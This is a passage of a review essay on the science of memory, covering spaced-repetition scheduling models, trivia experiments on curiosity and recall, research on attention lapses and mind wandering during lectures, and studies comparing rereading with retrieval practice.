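For a learner who always answers with quality 4, the change in ease is 0.1 − 1 × 0.10 = 0, so *E* stays at 2.5. The intervals are 1, 6, 15 (6 × 2.5) and 38 days (15 × 2.5 = 37.5, rounded up). A card first answered on day 0 comes back on days 1, 7, 22 and 60. If the learner then fails with quality 2, *E* drops by 0.32 to 2.18 and the card returns the next day. If the learner answers with quality 4 from then on, the intervals are 1, 6, 14 and 31 days.

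The rule never estimates the chance that the learner still knows the card, so it would give the same review dates to a medical student who must remember nearly everything and a tourist who is happy with half. Its growing intervals are plausible, since a memory that has survived several reviews can probably survive a longer wait. Pavlik and Anderson (2008), in *Using a Model to Compute the Optimal Schedule of Practice*, reach a similar conclusion by weighing the long-term benefit of waiting against the time lost to failed reviews. The interval that gives the most learning per minute increases with practice.

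Models that make similar predictions about past experiments can imply different review schedules. Lindsey and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulations of each of two models to find the best timing for three study sessions. Under the Pavlik-Anderson model, the best schedule almost always had a longer gap followed by a shorter one, while under the context model, equal or growing gaps were best for most material. The few relevant experiments seemed to support the context model, but most studies had used only two sessions, for which the models make similar predictions.

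A schedule can also help by directing effort to the right items. Pavlik and Anderson's *An ACT-R Model of Memory Applied to Finding the Optimal Schedule of Practice* describes a test in which a program always chose the word with the lowest estimated activation. Two days later, people recalled 82% of these words, compared with 80% of words practised at the widest possible spacing, but the difference was not statistically significant. They recalled only 73% of words practised on a schedule that the program had worked out for another person's words. Copying an optimised schedule was therefore of little use without the feedback that had produced it.

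### What the records of review software show

Flashcard programs record every review, so researchers can test models of forgetting on far more data than a laboratory could collect. Reddy, Labutov and colleagues (2016), in *Unbounded Human Learning*, analysed 859,591 reviews by 2,742 users of the program Mnemosyne. They used an exponential curve to predict the chance of recall from the card's difficulty, the time since the last review and the strength of the memory. Including the time since the last review improved the predictions. Estimating the strength of the memory from the user's past successes and failures on a card also worked better than estimating it from the number of times the user had seen the card. But the best of these models predicted recall only as well as one that ignored time and used the user's general ability and the card's difficulty.

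The language-learning company Duolingo developed a related method, half-life regression. *Adaptive Forgetting Curves for Spaced Repetition Language Learning* (2020) gives the probability of recall after Δ days as 2^(−Δ/*h*), where *h* is the memory's half-life. A word with a half-life of four days has an 84% chance of recall after one day, 50% after four and 25% after eight. The method estimates the half-life from features of the word and, in Duolingo's original version, from the learner's history with it. Settles and Meeder, who introduced the method in 2016, reported that it cut prediction error by at least 45% compared with earlier baselines.

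These models treat each card as an isolated fact. *DAS3H* (Choffin, Popineau and colleagues, 2019) instead tracks the skills needed to answer a question, so practising one problem can change the prediction for another that uses the same skill. On three educational data sets, it predicted answers better than models that included only skills or only forgetting. Tracking skills brings the method closer to testing whether learners can use knowledge in a new form.

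The largest public collection of review data comes from Anki. Open-spaced-repetition's *srs benchmark* describes about 727 million reviews by 10,000 users. The group's volunteers also develop FSRS, an algorithm that estimates how stable each memory is and the current chance of recalling it. *Memdora* (2026) notes that FSRS predicts recall with much less error than SuperMemo-2. The company SuperMemo, which sells a competing product, objects that the usual statistics are the wrong way to judge such an algorithm. The comparison is indeed awkward, because SuperMemo-2 produces intervals, which researchers have to convert into probabilities before scoring them.

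The newest comparison, *Interpretable Memory Models for Spaced Repetition* (Schill, 2026), tested FSRS-7, which has 34 adjustable weights, against a new model with seven. One measure was how often a model gives a randomly chosen successful review a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing would score 0.5. When tuned to each user's earlier reviews, FSRS-7 scored 0.752 and the smaller model 0.744. Most of the extra weights therefore add little accuracy, and even the better model often ranks a forgotten card above a remembered one.

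Neither score shows which program would help people remember more. Existing schedulers set the intervals in the records, so a model may predict well within that narrow range of intervals and fail when a new scheduler uses longer or shorter ones. Schill argues that a test set drawn from the same range cannot reveal this failure. Simulated learners can't show which program would work better either, because their behaviour comes from an assumed memory model.

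The records also make it hard to separate cause from selection. Under SuperMemo-2, a card reaches a 38-day interval only after four successes in a row, so reviews at long intervals mostly involve easy cards. If people often recall these cards, the long wait may have strengthened the memory, or the memory may already have been strong. Schill's model treats a successful review as evidence that the card was durable and raises its estimate of the card's durability. It predicts almost as well as FSRS-7 without assuming that the wait strengthened the memory.

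Flashcard programs also collect almost no data from people who quit after a week, and the Mnemosyne analysis excluded users with fewer than five reviews. The remaining users chose to use flashcards, wrote or selected many of their own cards, and grade their own answers. The program has no record of whether they also came across a word in a novel or a conversation between reviews. Recalling the back of a card doesn't show that they could explain the answer to a child who asks about it in different words.

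Researchers can avoid most of these problems only by running a comparison in which they decide who reviews what, and when. In *Improving Students' Long-Term Knowledge Retention Through Personalized Review*, Lindsey, Shroyer and colleagues (2014) did this in a semester-long language course at a middle school, giving each review strategy the same amount of time. On an exam after the semester ended, personalised review gave 16.5% better retention than massed study and 10.0% better than the same spaced schedule for everyone.

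## Experiments on curiosity and memory for answers

Review programs schedule reviews based on when a person last saw an answer and how hard it is to remember, but not on whether the person wanted to know it. Someone who looks up why the sky is blue because the question has bothered them all day may remember the explanation better than someone who comes across it in a textbook. Psychologists have tested this idea mostly with trivia questions, because a person can become curious about one and learn the answer in under a minute.

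### The trivia method

Participants read a question, such as which animal's milk does not curdle, and in many versions of the experiment type a guess. They rate how curious they are about the answer and how confident they are of knowing it. After a few seconds they see the answer (the camel) and move on to the next question. Minutes, days or weeks later, the researchers ask the questions again. Participants usually don't expect this test, so they have little reason to rehearse the answers.

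The researchers then compare each person's recall of the answers they were curious about with their recall of the others. This rules out the explanation that curious people have better memories. Most studies also leave out questions a person could already answer, since getting those right later would not show any learning.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2009), in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, used the method to test the information-gap account of curiosity, which one of them, George Loewenstein, had proposed in 1994. On this account, people who know almost nothing about a subject barely notice what they are missing. A little knowledge makes them want more, and their curiosity fades once they know enough. Nineteen students at the California Institute of Technology answered 40 questions, and their ratings fitted the curve

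*C* = −0.49 − 0.39*P* + 4.77*P*(1 − *P*).

Here *P* is confidence, from 0 to 1, and *C* is curiosity, in standard deviations above or below the person's own average. Curiosity is about half a standard deviation below average when people have no confidence in their guess, half a standard deviation above when they think the guess has an even chance of being right, and 0.88 below when they are certain. The account predicts this rise and fall. But the correlation between curiosity and uncertainty was only 0.44, so uncertainty accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the curiosity ratings.

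In a separate experiment, ten students had 25 tokens to spend on the answers to 50 questions, so buying one answer meant giving up another. Twenty others had to wait 5 to 25 seconds for each answer or skip it. In both groups, students were more likely to spend a token or wait when they were more curious, which suggests that they valued the answer as a reward.

To test memory, Kang and colleagues gave the task to 16 students and then unexpectedly invited them back. Twelve returned after 11 to 16 days. For questions they had first guessed wrong, they remembered the answers they had been most curious about much better than those they had been least curious about (*d* = 1.11). The effect is very large, but with 12 people it could easily be an overestimate.

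Gruber, Gelman and Ranganath (2014), in *States of Curiosity Modulate Hippocampus-Dependent Learning via the Dopaminergic Circuit*, found a similar advantage with more questions. Each participant rated questions from a pool of 375 until they had 56 that made them curious and 56 that did not, leaving out any they were confident they could answer. About 19 people then saw the questions and answers in a brain scanner. About 70 minutes later, they recalled 70.6% of the answers they had been curious about and 54.1% of the others. A second group of about 28 people, tested a day later, recalled 45.9% and 28.1%, respectively.

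At both delays, recall was about 17 percentage points higher for answers people were curious about than for the others. Since this advantage was already there after an hour, curiosity may mainly have helped people take in the answers, without slowing forgetting afterwards. But recall in the later group was 35% lower for answers people were curious about and 48% lower for the others, so in relative terms people seem to have forgotten the interesting answers more slowly. Different people took the two tests, and only one group studied in a scanner, so we can't tell from this comparison which description is right.

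### What happens in the brain

In a study by Kang and colleagues, students who read a question that made them curious showed more activity in the left caudate, a region involved in anticipating rewards. After a wrong guess, greater curiosity also went with more activity in memory-related regions when the answer appeared. Gruber and colleagues found that activity rose with curiosity when people read the question, but not when they saw the answer. It rose in the midbrain, which releases the chemical messenger dopamine, and in the nucleus accumbens, which responds to rewards. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and the right hippocampus while people read the question also predicted which of the interesting answers they would later recall.

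Both studies therefore link curiosity to the anticipation of a reward, although Kang and colleagues found no effect in the nucleus accumbens. Scanners measure changes in blood oxygen, so dopamine's role is inferred. The pattern may also differ in children. *Neural responses to state curiosity in young children* reports that, in analyses specified in advance, curiosity made no difference to activity in the nucleus accumbens or the hippocampus during learning.

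Gruber and colleagues describe an experiment by Murayama and Kuhbandner in which paying people improved their memory for the answers to dull questions but not for the answers to interesting ones. A student may therefore remember something without being curious about it if they have another good reason to learn it.

Gruber and Ranganath (2019), in *How Curiosity Enhances Hippocampus-Dependent Memory*, combined such findings into an account they call PACE, for prediction, appraisal, curiosity and exploration. The process starts with a prediction error, when something does not match what a person expected. Gruber and Ranganath propose that the hippocampus detects errors about the surroundings, such as when the furniture in a familiar room has been rearranged. They propose that the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that responds to mental conflict, detects gaps in knowledge, such as when a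 person can't answer a question they thought they could.

In this account, the person then appraises the situation using the lateral prefrontal cortex. A loud bang in an unfamiliar street may make them curious if they take it for a champagne cork, and anxious if they take it for a gunshot. A student who finds a gap in their knowledge while doing homework may become curious about the answer or decide that they are hopeless at the subject. If a person becomes curious, the midbrain releases dopamine and they start looking for information. They pay closer attention to the answer, and dopamine then helps the hippocampus stabilise the memory.

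A cycle of curiosity ends when the answer fills the gap in a person's knowledge, unless the answer raises a new question. Someone who learns why the sky is blue may wonder why it isn't violet, since air scatters violet light even more strongly than blue.

Gruber and Ranganath present the links between brain regions as proposals. They also note that participants in most experiments wait passively for an answer, so these studies provide little evidence about how active exploration affects memory.

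### Wanting an answer and liking it

People can be very curious about a question and then find the answer disappointing. In *Curiosity in younger and older adults*, Hirsch, Fisher and Cyr (2026) asked 80 adults with an average age of 20 and 80 with an average age of 71 to guess the answers to 70 questions. Participants rated their curiosity and confidence, then saw each answer for six seconds and rated how satisfying it was. Seven days later they tried to recall the answers.

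People's satisfaction with an answer predicted whether they recalled it, but their curiosity did not. Each extra point of satisfaction on the ten-point scale multiplied the odds of recall by 1.19, while each extra point of curiosity multiplied them by 0.99, which is practically no change. A person with a 40% chance of recalling one answer would have about a 53% chance of recalling another that was three points more satisfying. The pattern was similar in both age groups.

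Curiosity may still help memory. Hirsch and colleagues put curiosity, confidence and satisfaction into the same statistical model, so the estimate for curiosity shows how it relates to memory when confidence in the guess and satisfaction with the answer are held constant. If curiosity makes an answer more satisfying, and that satisfaction makes it more memorable, the whole benefit shows up in the estimate for satisfaction. Hirsch and colleagues describe a study of 1,495 people by Fastrich and colleagues in which interest before the answer predicted memory largely through satisfaction, though it also had some predictive power of its own.

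Satisfaction ratings have a similar problem, because people give them after seeing the answer. An answer that fits with what someone already knows may be both pleasing and easy to remember, without the pleasure improving memory.

Hirsch and colleagues also calculated an "information prediction error" by subtracting a person's curiosity about a question from their satisfaction with the answer. People remembered answers better when this difference was larger, as Marvin and Shohamy had found earlier. Satisfaction alone would explain this result as well as the idea that answers are memorable when they exceed expectations. If the difference itself mattered, greater curiosity should have lowered recall by about as much as greater satisfaction raised it, but in the model with separate ratings, curiosity had almost no effect.

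Sobczak, Steiger and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity and surprise differentially affect memory depending on age*, found that curiosity improved recall in both younger and older adults, but that surprise had less effect in the older group. They suggest that older people know more about the world, so an unexpected answer departs less from their predictions. Fandakova and Gruber (2020) studied 60 people aged 10 to 14 in *States of curiosity and interest enhance memory differently in adolescents*. They found that curiosity improved memory across this age range, while interest in the answer itself gave adolescents a larger extra benefit than it gave children.

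### Memory for unrelated material

If curiosity puts the brain into a state that favours learning, it should also help people remember other things they see at the time. Gruber and colleagues tested this by showing an unrelated face during the 14-second wait between each question and its answer. Recognition scores, corrected for false alarms, were 42.4% for faces seen while curious and 38.2% for the others. A day later, the advantage was significant only for faces that people were confident they had seen. Murphy, Dehmelt and colleagues later found that the benefit depended on how soon the face appeared after the question (*Temporal proximity to the elicitation of curiosity is key for enhancing memory*, 2021).

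A teacher who tries to use this effect by asking an intriguing question just before a dull part of the lesson may make that part slightly harder to remember. Keller, Salvi and colleagues (2024), a group that included Gruber, tested something close to this with 239 people in *States of epistemic curiosity interfere with memory for incidental scholastic facts*. They paired trivia questions with unrelated school facts, for example that Argentina fought alongside Brazil and Uruguay against Paraguay in the War of the Triple Alliance. Some participants saw the fact straight after rating their curiosity, some four seconds later, and some after the trivia answer. In all three groups, people scored about four or five percentage points lower on facts that followed the more intriguing questions.

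Keller and colleagues suggest that a person still thinking about one piece of verbal information has less attention for another, while a face competes less with verbal information. The test came about a minute after the session, so it could not show any benefit that takes hours to develop, and it did not cover the trivia answers. Still, the result suggests that teachers could use an intriguing question to introduce material that answers it.

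### When a question comes back

People may lose interest in a question they have seen before, a problem that does not arise in single-exposure experiments. Chen, Whatley and colleagues (2025), in *Does repetition enhance curiosity to learn trivia question answers?*, showed students 30 questions without answers. The students then saw the same questions mixed with 30 new ones, this time with the answers, and took a test 24 hours later.

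Among the 139 students in the first experiment, curiosity about the repeated questions did not change significantly. It averaged 5.14 out of 10 on the first showing and 5.07 on the second, compared with 5.26 for the new questions. In the second experiment, 141 other students had to guess each answer before seeing it. Their curiosity about the repeated questions rose from 5.36 to 5.77, slightly above the 5.66 for new ones.

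Most of that rise probably came from guessing. Students guessed at repeated questions only on the second showing, and their ratings for new questions, which they also guessed at, were only about a tenth of a point lower. Repetition itself therefore changed curiosity very little.

Seeing a question twice did not significantly improve memory for its answer either. Students recalled 54% of the answers to repeated questions and 53% of the others in the first experiment, and 56% and 55% in the second. Greater curiosity predicted better recall in both experiments. This doesn't conflict with the results of Hirsch and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues did not measure satisfaction. Students also recalled answers better when they had guessed wrong than when they had not guessed, a pattern that experiments on unsolved problems examine more directly.

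Trying to remember an answer may revive curiosity about it. Brooks, Whitehead and Köhler (2023), in *When familiarity not novelty motivates information-seeking behaviour*, had people study pairs of faces and names and later let them choose which names to see. After trying to recall the names, people tended to choose the names of faces they had studied over those of new faces. The preference was strongest when they were moderately confident in their recall, much as curiosity about trivia peaks when people think a guess might be right. Someone who tries to explain the blue sky from memory and gets halfway may therefore be more likely to want the answer again than someone who only sees the question again.

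An answer can also affect which question people pursue next. *Learning Reinforces Curiosity* compares two theories, using the choices of 5,831 people who could wait for the answers to questions or skip them. According to the optimal-arousal theory, satisfying curiosity reduces it, as a meal reduces hunger. According to the learned-reward theory, people learn from a satisfying answer that such questions are worth asking, so they become more curious. The results favoured the learned-reward theory. People were more curious after satisfying answers than after dissatisfying ones, but only about questions related to what they had just learned.

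People's own tastes partly determine which answers satisfy them. To address this, Chen, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Age-Related Changes in Curiosity*, wrote interesting and boring stories to go with photographs. After reading part of a story, 68 young and 65 older adults rated how much they wanted to know the rest. Interesting stories made them more curious, although the effect was about half as large in older adults. Because the researchers decided which stories would be interesting, this is firmer evidence that a rewarding answer can increase curiosity.

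A satisfying explanation of why the sky is blue might lead someone to ask about red sunsets, which would give them practice using the explanation in a new form. But they might instead move on to rainbows and never check whether they can still explain the sky's color.

### Why rated curiosity is weak evidence of cause

In nearly all of these experiments, people report how curious they are, and the researchers do not control their curiosity. A football fan will probably be more curious about a question on the World Cup than about one on opera. The fan will also find the football answer easier to remember, because it connects with many things they already know. Curiosity and recall would then rise together even if curiosity had no effect on memory.

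Researchers have tried to separate the effect of curiosity from that of prior knowledge statistically. Kang and colleagues found that curiosity still predicted recall after they adjusted for people's confidence in their guesses, and Gruber and Ranganath cite studies in which curiosity's benefit to memory did not depend on prior knowledge. But confidence in one answer is a poor measure of how much someone knows about a subject. A sports fan who doesn't know who won a particular match will report low confidence but still have an advantage in remembering the winner's name.

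The answers to interesting questions may also be more memorable in themselves. Keller and colleagues' question pool included how much rain Nebraska gets in a year (23.6 inches) and what the moon smells like, according to astronauts (burnt gunpowder). Most people would probably remember the gunpowder better even if they hadn't been curious about either question. Researchers can adjust for the average difficulty of each question, as Hirsch and colleagues did, but this does not account for one person's special interest in a topic.

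The experiments with faces avoid part of the problem, because knowing about football should not help anyone recognise a stranger. They are some of the better evidence that curiosity itself affects memory, but the effect was only about four percentage points and reversed when Keller and colleagues used school facts. A more direct experiment would raise curiosity about randomly chosen questions, for example by telling some participants that a question had stumped several experts, and then compare memory for the same answer with and without that remark.

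### Short delays and single exposures

The studies that Gruber and Ranganath reviewed tested memory after delays of zero to three weeks, and the later experiments described here stayed within that range, so none of them can show whether people still remember an answer they were curious about a year later. The final test also usually repeats the original question, so it does not check whether people can use what they learned in a new form. For example, someone may remember that camel's milk does not curdle without knowing why.

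Participants typically saw each answer once. In the experiments by Hirsch and colleagues and by Chen, Whatley and colleagues, they saw it for five or six seconds. During the session they could not read a second source, work out an explanation or spend longer on a question that interested them, so a memory advantage after one brief exposure cannot show what sustained inquiry would add.

Some participants may also have revisited the answers on their own. A person who enjoys learning what the moon smells like might tell a friend that evening, and so practise recalling it. On a test two weeks later, the effect of that practice would look like a stronger memory from the first encounter. Retelling is unlikely to explain the large advantage that Gruber and colleagues found after 70 minutes, but it could explain part of the advantage after longer delays. To find out, researchers would have to ask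 people how often they had thought or talked about each answer before the test.

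## Experiments on sustained attention during learning

In the trivia experiments, people had to concentrate on each answer for only a few seconds, but an hour-long lecture gives them many more chances to drift off. *Task-unrelated thought during educational activities* (2022), a meta-analysis, estimates that students spend about 30% of their learning time thinking about something else. If curiosity helps memory partly by keeping attention on the answer, as Gruber and Ranganath propose, attention should measurably affect what people remember.

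### How researchers measure attention

The most common method is to interrupt people at unpredictable moments and ask what they were just thinking about. These thought probes work only if people notice that their minds have wandered and are willing to admit it. Shelat and Schooler, in *The Costs and Benefits of Mind-Wandering*, cite evidence that people keener to make a good impression report less mind-wandering. Yes-or-no probes also don't distinguish between kinds of lapse. In *Predicting lapses of attention with sleep-like slow waves*, 26 people doing monotonous tasks said they were concentrating at about 48% of probes, thinking about something else at about 40%, and thinking about nothing at 12%.

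Reaction times let researchers measure attention without self-report. In a typical task, people see a new photograph every second and press one key for outdoor scenes, which make up 90% of the photographs, and another for indoor scenes. When their attention slips, they tend to press the usual key quickly out of habit and get the rare scenes wrong. In *Recognition memory fluctuates with sustained attention regardless of task relevance*, Corriveau, Chao and colleagues (2024) found that both faster and more erratic pressing preceded such errors. The two signs were almost unrelated within each person, so they may reflect different kinds of lapse. The method requires constant responses, which people don't give while they read or listen.

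Researchers can also record the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). Alpha waves, at about 8 to 14 cycles per second, tend to grow stronger when attention lapses. Pupils tend to shrink when people are drowsy, but *Tracking the Dynamics of Mind Wandering* notes that lapses depend on the direction of attention as well as on arousal, so an alert daydreamer might look attentive. In *Task-irrelevant stimuli robustly drive phasic pupil-linked arousal*, people's pupils responded more strongly to words they later recalled, but irrelevant sounds that widened the pupils had only a weak effect on memory.

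### A second task during study or recall

An experimenter can draw attention away from learning by adding a second task. Fergus Craik and three colleagues did this in four experiments, reported in *The effects of divided attention on encoding and retrieval processes* (1996). People listened to words or word pairs and later tried to remember them. Some also had to press keys in response to signals on a screen, either while they listened or while they tried to remember.

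The second task greatly reduced memory when people did it during study. When they did it during recall, it reduced memory slightly or not at all, but their key presses slowed down more than during study. Remembering therefore takes attention, and people seem to protect their recall at the expense of the other task. Instructions about which task to favour changed how much people remembered when they applied during study, but not during recall.

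In *Effects of divided attention at encoding and retrieval*, Craik, Eftekhari and Binns (2018) tested each of 48 undergraduates in every condition. The students saw nine lists of 18 words and tried to recall each list straight afterwards. During some study or recall periods, they also listened to a stream of digits and called out whenever they heard three odd ones in a row. They recalled the most words without the digit task, fewer when they did it during recall, and the fewest when they did it during study. They caught 96% of the odd-digit runs when that was their only task, 73% during recall and 57% during study.

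In this experiment, the second task also suffered more during study, whereas in 1996 it suffered more during recall. Which stage disrupts the second task more seems to depend on the task. The finding that distraction harms memory more during study than during recall is more consistent, and *The Asymmetrical Effects of Divided Attention on Encoding and Retrieval Processes* reports it in four further experiments.

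A person who reads about why the sky is blue while following a conversation may never store the explanation, and if so, concentrating hard a month later cannot recover it. If they did store it, they can probably explain it to a child while cooking dinner, though perhaps more slowly.

The effect of distraction is less clear when people return to an answer to strengthen it. Kessler, Vandermorris and colleagues (2014), in *Divided Attention Improves Delayed, but Not Immediate Retrieval of a Consolidated Memory*, describe earlier results as inconsistent. In their experiment, people took a first memory test 24 hours after learning, and a distraction during that test improved their performance on a delayed second test. The distraction may have made remembering harder and so given people better practice, but it would be premature to recommend distraction during review.

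### Lapses that happen by themselves

People often don't notice when their minds wander, although they know they are dividing their attention when they do two things at once. Madore, Khazenzon and colleagues studied spontaneous lapses in *Memory failure predicted by attention lapsing and media multitasking* (2020) by recording the EEG and pupil size of 80 young adults during a memory task. On each memory trial, participants first saw a cue indicating what to decide about the next object, such as whether it was new, and then saw the object.

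People were more likely to forget an object when they had stronger alpha waves and smaller pupils in the second before the cue. The same measures in the second before the object did not predict memory. After a lapse in attention, the brain also responded less strongly to the cue, possibly because people had taken in their instructions less well. But this weaker response accounted for at most about a tenth of the link between lapses and forgetting.

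This may not contradict Craik's finding that distraction during recall does little harm. Craik's participants already knew what they were trying to remember and could slow down on the other task, while Madore's participants may have lost focus before they began trying. The two results are also different kinds of evidence, because Madore and colleagues did not cause the lapses. Tiredness, for instance, could affect both a person's pupils and their memory.

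A poster abstract from a Cognitive Neuroscience Society meeting describes a more direct test. When a person's pupils suggested a lapse in attention, a computer prompted them to refocus just before the memory question. Memory on those trials was nearly as good as on trials without lapses, although some people benefited much more than others.

Madore and colleagues also found that people who made more errors on a separate attention task had poorer memories, with correlations between −0.36 and −0.42. People who more often used several media at once, such as texting while watching television, also remembered less. Those correlations were about −0.3, which corresponds to about a tenth of the variation in memory. Multitasking might weaken attention, or people who are easily distracted might multitask more.

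Lapses during study seem to affect memory too. In *Forgetting from lapses of sustained attention* (deBettencourt, Norman and Turk-Browne, 2017), 32 students saw 500 photographs in the indoor-outdoor task and then took a surprise memory test. They were more likely to remember a rare scene if they had been pressing slowly just before it, a sign of good attention. The evidence was weak, however, and one of the two statistical tests fell short of the usual standard.

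In a second experiment, with 24 students, the computer tracked each student's last three reaction times and inserted a rare scene only when the student was pressing unusually slowly or fast. Students later remembered 38% of the scenes shown during slow pressing and 24% of those shown during fast pressing. The gap was the same size (40% against 26%) when the researchers counted only scenes that students had categorised correctly, so it did not arise just because errors interfered with memory.

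This design rules out memorable pictures having happened to coincide with good attention, because the computer determined when they appeared. But the experiment did not control attention itself, and pressing speed may also reflect other processes, such as movement control.

Corriveau and colleagues found a similar relationship in an online experiment with 92 people. They then tested two groups, of 188 and 185 people, by showing them irrelevant pictures alongside the relevant ones. People remembered both kinds better when they were paying closer attention. Attentive people therefore seem to take in more of everything in view, much as Gruber's curious participants remembered unrelated faces. All these experiments tested recognition of photographs, which is very different from understanding an explanation.

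### Mind wandering and learning

In the 2022 meta-analysis of studies using lessons and texts, the average correlation between unrelated thoughts and learning was −0.27, so differences in mind wandering accounted for about 7% of the differences in learning. *The Mind's Wanderlust* (Ebbert, Zamecnik and colleagues, 2025) pooled 28 samples and separated unrelated thoughts from distracting thoughts about the task, such as how to apply what was being learned. Unrelated thoughts took up 29% of the time and were associated with poorer learning. Task-related thoughts took up 23% and were not significantly correlated with learning. A revised version of the analysis, *Task-Related Interference During Educational Activities*, lowers the share of task-related thoughts to about 21% and still finds no significant correlation.

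A student who knows little about physics may get lost in a lecture, stop listening and then fail the test. In that case, poor understanding may cause mind wandering rather than result from it. Interest in the subject could also affect both attention and understanding. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to change how much people's minds wander.

Shelat and Schooler describe one such experiment, in which Forrin and colleagues seated students near an actor who either took notes attentively or slouched and looked around. Students near the inattentive actor reported less focus, took fewer notes and remembered less of the lecture. When McHale and Kane tried something similar in an online lecture with recorded classmates, people's minds wandered more but their test scores did not fall, which McHale and Kane attributed to weaknesses in the test.

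### Tests between parts of a lecture

Szpunar, Khan and Schacter (2013), in *Interpolated memory tests reduce mind wandering and improve learning of online lectures*, tried to keep students' attention on a lecture by testing them on it along the way. They divided a 21-minute statistics video into four parts. After each part, all students did arithmetic for a minute. One group then answered six questions about that part, while the other did more arithmetic after the first three parts and answered questions only after the last. Both groups expected that a test might follow any part.

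In the first experiment, with 32 students, the regularly tested group answered 84% of the questions about the last part correctly, compared with 59% in the other group. The second experiment, with 48 students, added a group that read the questions together with the answers. Each student also answered one thought probe during each part.

| Second experiment | Tested each time | Read questions and answers | Arithmetic only |
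|---|---|---|---|
| Probes at which minds had wandered | 19% | 39% | 41% |
| Slides with students' own notes | 24% | 9% | 7% |
| Correct answers on the last part | 89% | 65% | 70% |

On a final test of the whole lecture, students from both experiments who had taken every test scored 90%, compared with 76% for those who had read the answers and 68% for those who had done only arithmetic. These differences combine the effects of attention and recall practice, since practising recall of the first three parts would help even if attention had stayed the same. The earlier scores for the last part are better evidence about attention, because nobody had yet practised recalling it.

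The effect on mind wandering looks large (*d* = 1.05 compared with reading the answers), but each group had only 16 students, and each student was probed four times. The tested group reported mind wandering about 12 times, and the group that read the answers about 25 times. Students could also take notes, so the tests may have reduced mind wandering mainly by encouraging them to write more.

*Interpolated testing and content pretesting as interventions to reduce task-unrelated thoughts* (Welhaf, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) reviews two later experiments by Jing and colleagues and reports a larger one in which nobody could take notes. All three experiments compared tests with rereading.

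| Experiment | Students compared | Mind wandering with tests | Mind wandering with rereading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szpunar and colleagues, second experiment | 32 | 19% | 39% |
| Jing and colleagues, first experiment | 36 | 21% | 24% |
| Jing and colleagues, second experiment | 36 | 3% | 15% |
| Welhaf and colleagues | 195 | 40% | 47% |

The two results from Jing and colleagues differ partly because the researchers changed the question. In the first experiment, they asked only whether people's minds had wandered. In the second, they counted thoughts about earlier parts of the lecture separately, and these were more common with tests (20%) than with rereading (10%). Adding them to the other off-task thoughts gives totals of 23% and 25%, close to the figures from the first experiment. The tests may therefore have changed what people thought about more than how often they stopped attending to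 the speaker. But Welhaf and colleagues, who also asked about lecture-related thoughts, did not find more of them with tests.

In Welhaf's experiment, the tests modestly reduced mind wandering (*d* = 0.29) and did not improve scores on the final test. Attention could still matter for learning, since students whose minds wandered more scored lower, with a correlation of −0.39. Even if that correlation were entirely causal, reducing mind wandering by 0.29 standard deviations should raise scores by only 0.29 × 0.39, or about 0.11 standard deviations. The experiment was large enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.4, so it could easily have missed an effect of 0.11.

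A test might help people concentrate because it shows them what they have failed to learn, whereas answers on a page can look familiar. If so, sustained attention and revisiting support each other, because attention helps people take in an explanation and trying to recall it makes them attend to what comes next. The evidence that recall improves later attention currently consists of four small experiments with conflicting results and one larger experiment that found a small effect.

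### Can people train their attention?

Other researchers have tried to improve students' attention directly. *Taming a wandering attention* tested a short mindfulness course taught alongside a required university course. Students practised noticing when their minds had wandered and bringing them back. Afterwards, their minds wandered less during a laboratory button-pressing task. But students' timetables determined who joined which group, and the comparison group was still waiting for the training, so the trained students may have tried harder because they expected to do better.

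Better performance on a button-pressing task also does not yet show that training helps students learn. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign students to mindfulness or an equally engaging course, then compare what they remembered from ordinary lessons. For now, there is somewhat more reason to change the lesson than to train the student. Teachers can add short tests, or encourage note-taking, which Welhaf and colleagues say reduced mind wandering in an earlier experiment, at least among students who knew little about the subject.

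Motivation may also matter. Sigle (2025), in *Distracted while learning*, describes a review of 134 studies of mind wandering in which emotions and motivation hardly featured. Students in Welhaf's experiment who found the lecture more interesting reported much less mind wandering, but they rated their interest afterwards, so it is hard to tell which came first.

### From one lecture to several weeks

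A person who stays with a question for weeks also does other things, and their mind wanders back to the question now and then. Shelat and Schooler describe an experiment by Nicosia and Balota that reproduces a small part of this. People studied sets of pictures, sounds and words, then did an easy task while some of the pictures or sounds reappeared, which drew their thoughts back to what they had studied. On a later test, they were generally faster to recall the cued items correctly than the others. People whose thoughts returned most often to the studied material gained the most.

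Thinking about the earlier material during the easy task would count as a lapse of attention, but it was also a way of revisiting that material. This happened within one experiment, however, and in the lecture studies by Szpunar and Welhaf, the final tests also took place in the same session. Those studies show that attention affects what people take in at a single encounter. Few researchers have followed people's attention to one question over days or weeks, so it remains unclear how much spontaneous revisiting adds to deliberate review.

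## Experiments on repeated testing and spaced review

Deliberate review is easier to study than spontaneous revisiting because researchers can decide when people return to an answer and whether they reread it or try to recall it.

### Rereading compared with recall

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, compared rereading a text with recalling it from memory. In their first experiment, 120 students studied two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters, for seven minutes each. They then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down whatever they could remember of the other, with no feedback on what they had left out. Separate groups took a final test after five minutes, two days or a week.

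| Delay before the final test | Recall after rereading | Recall after one practice test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

Students scored six percentage points lower on the immediate test after practising recall than after rereading, but fourteen points higher on the later tests. Seeing the material again can't explain the gain, because students recalled only about 70% of a passage during practice, whereas they saw all of it when rereading.

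In the second experiment, 180 other students worked on one passage for four periods. One group read it in all four periods, another read it in the first three and recalled it in the last, and a third read it in the first and recalled it in the other three.

| | Read four times | Read three times, recalled once | Read once, recalled three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of complete readings | 14.2 | 10.3 | 3.4 |
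| Recall after 5 minutes | 83% | 78% | 71% |
| Recall after 1 week | 40% | 56% | 61% |
| Predicted memory after a week (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

The students who only read were the most confident and remembered the least a week later. They also found the passage less interesting than the other groups did, perhaps because 14 readings had bored them. A person who rereads an explanation many times may therefore lose some of the curiosity that led them to it.

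The second experiment is weaker evidence than the first because its groups spent different amounts of time on the passage. Reading periods lasted five minutes and recall periods lasted ten, so the group that recalled three times spent 35 minutes and the group that only read spent 20. Karpicke later described the total time as matched, but this is true only of the first experiment. The second experiment also gives little reason to recall three times in a row, since the difference between 61% and 56% was not statistically significant.

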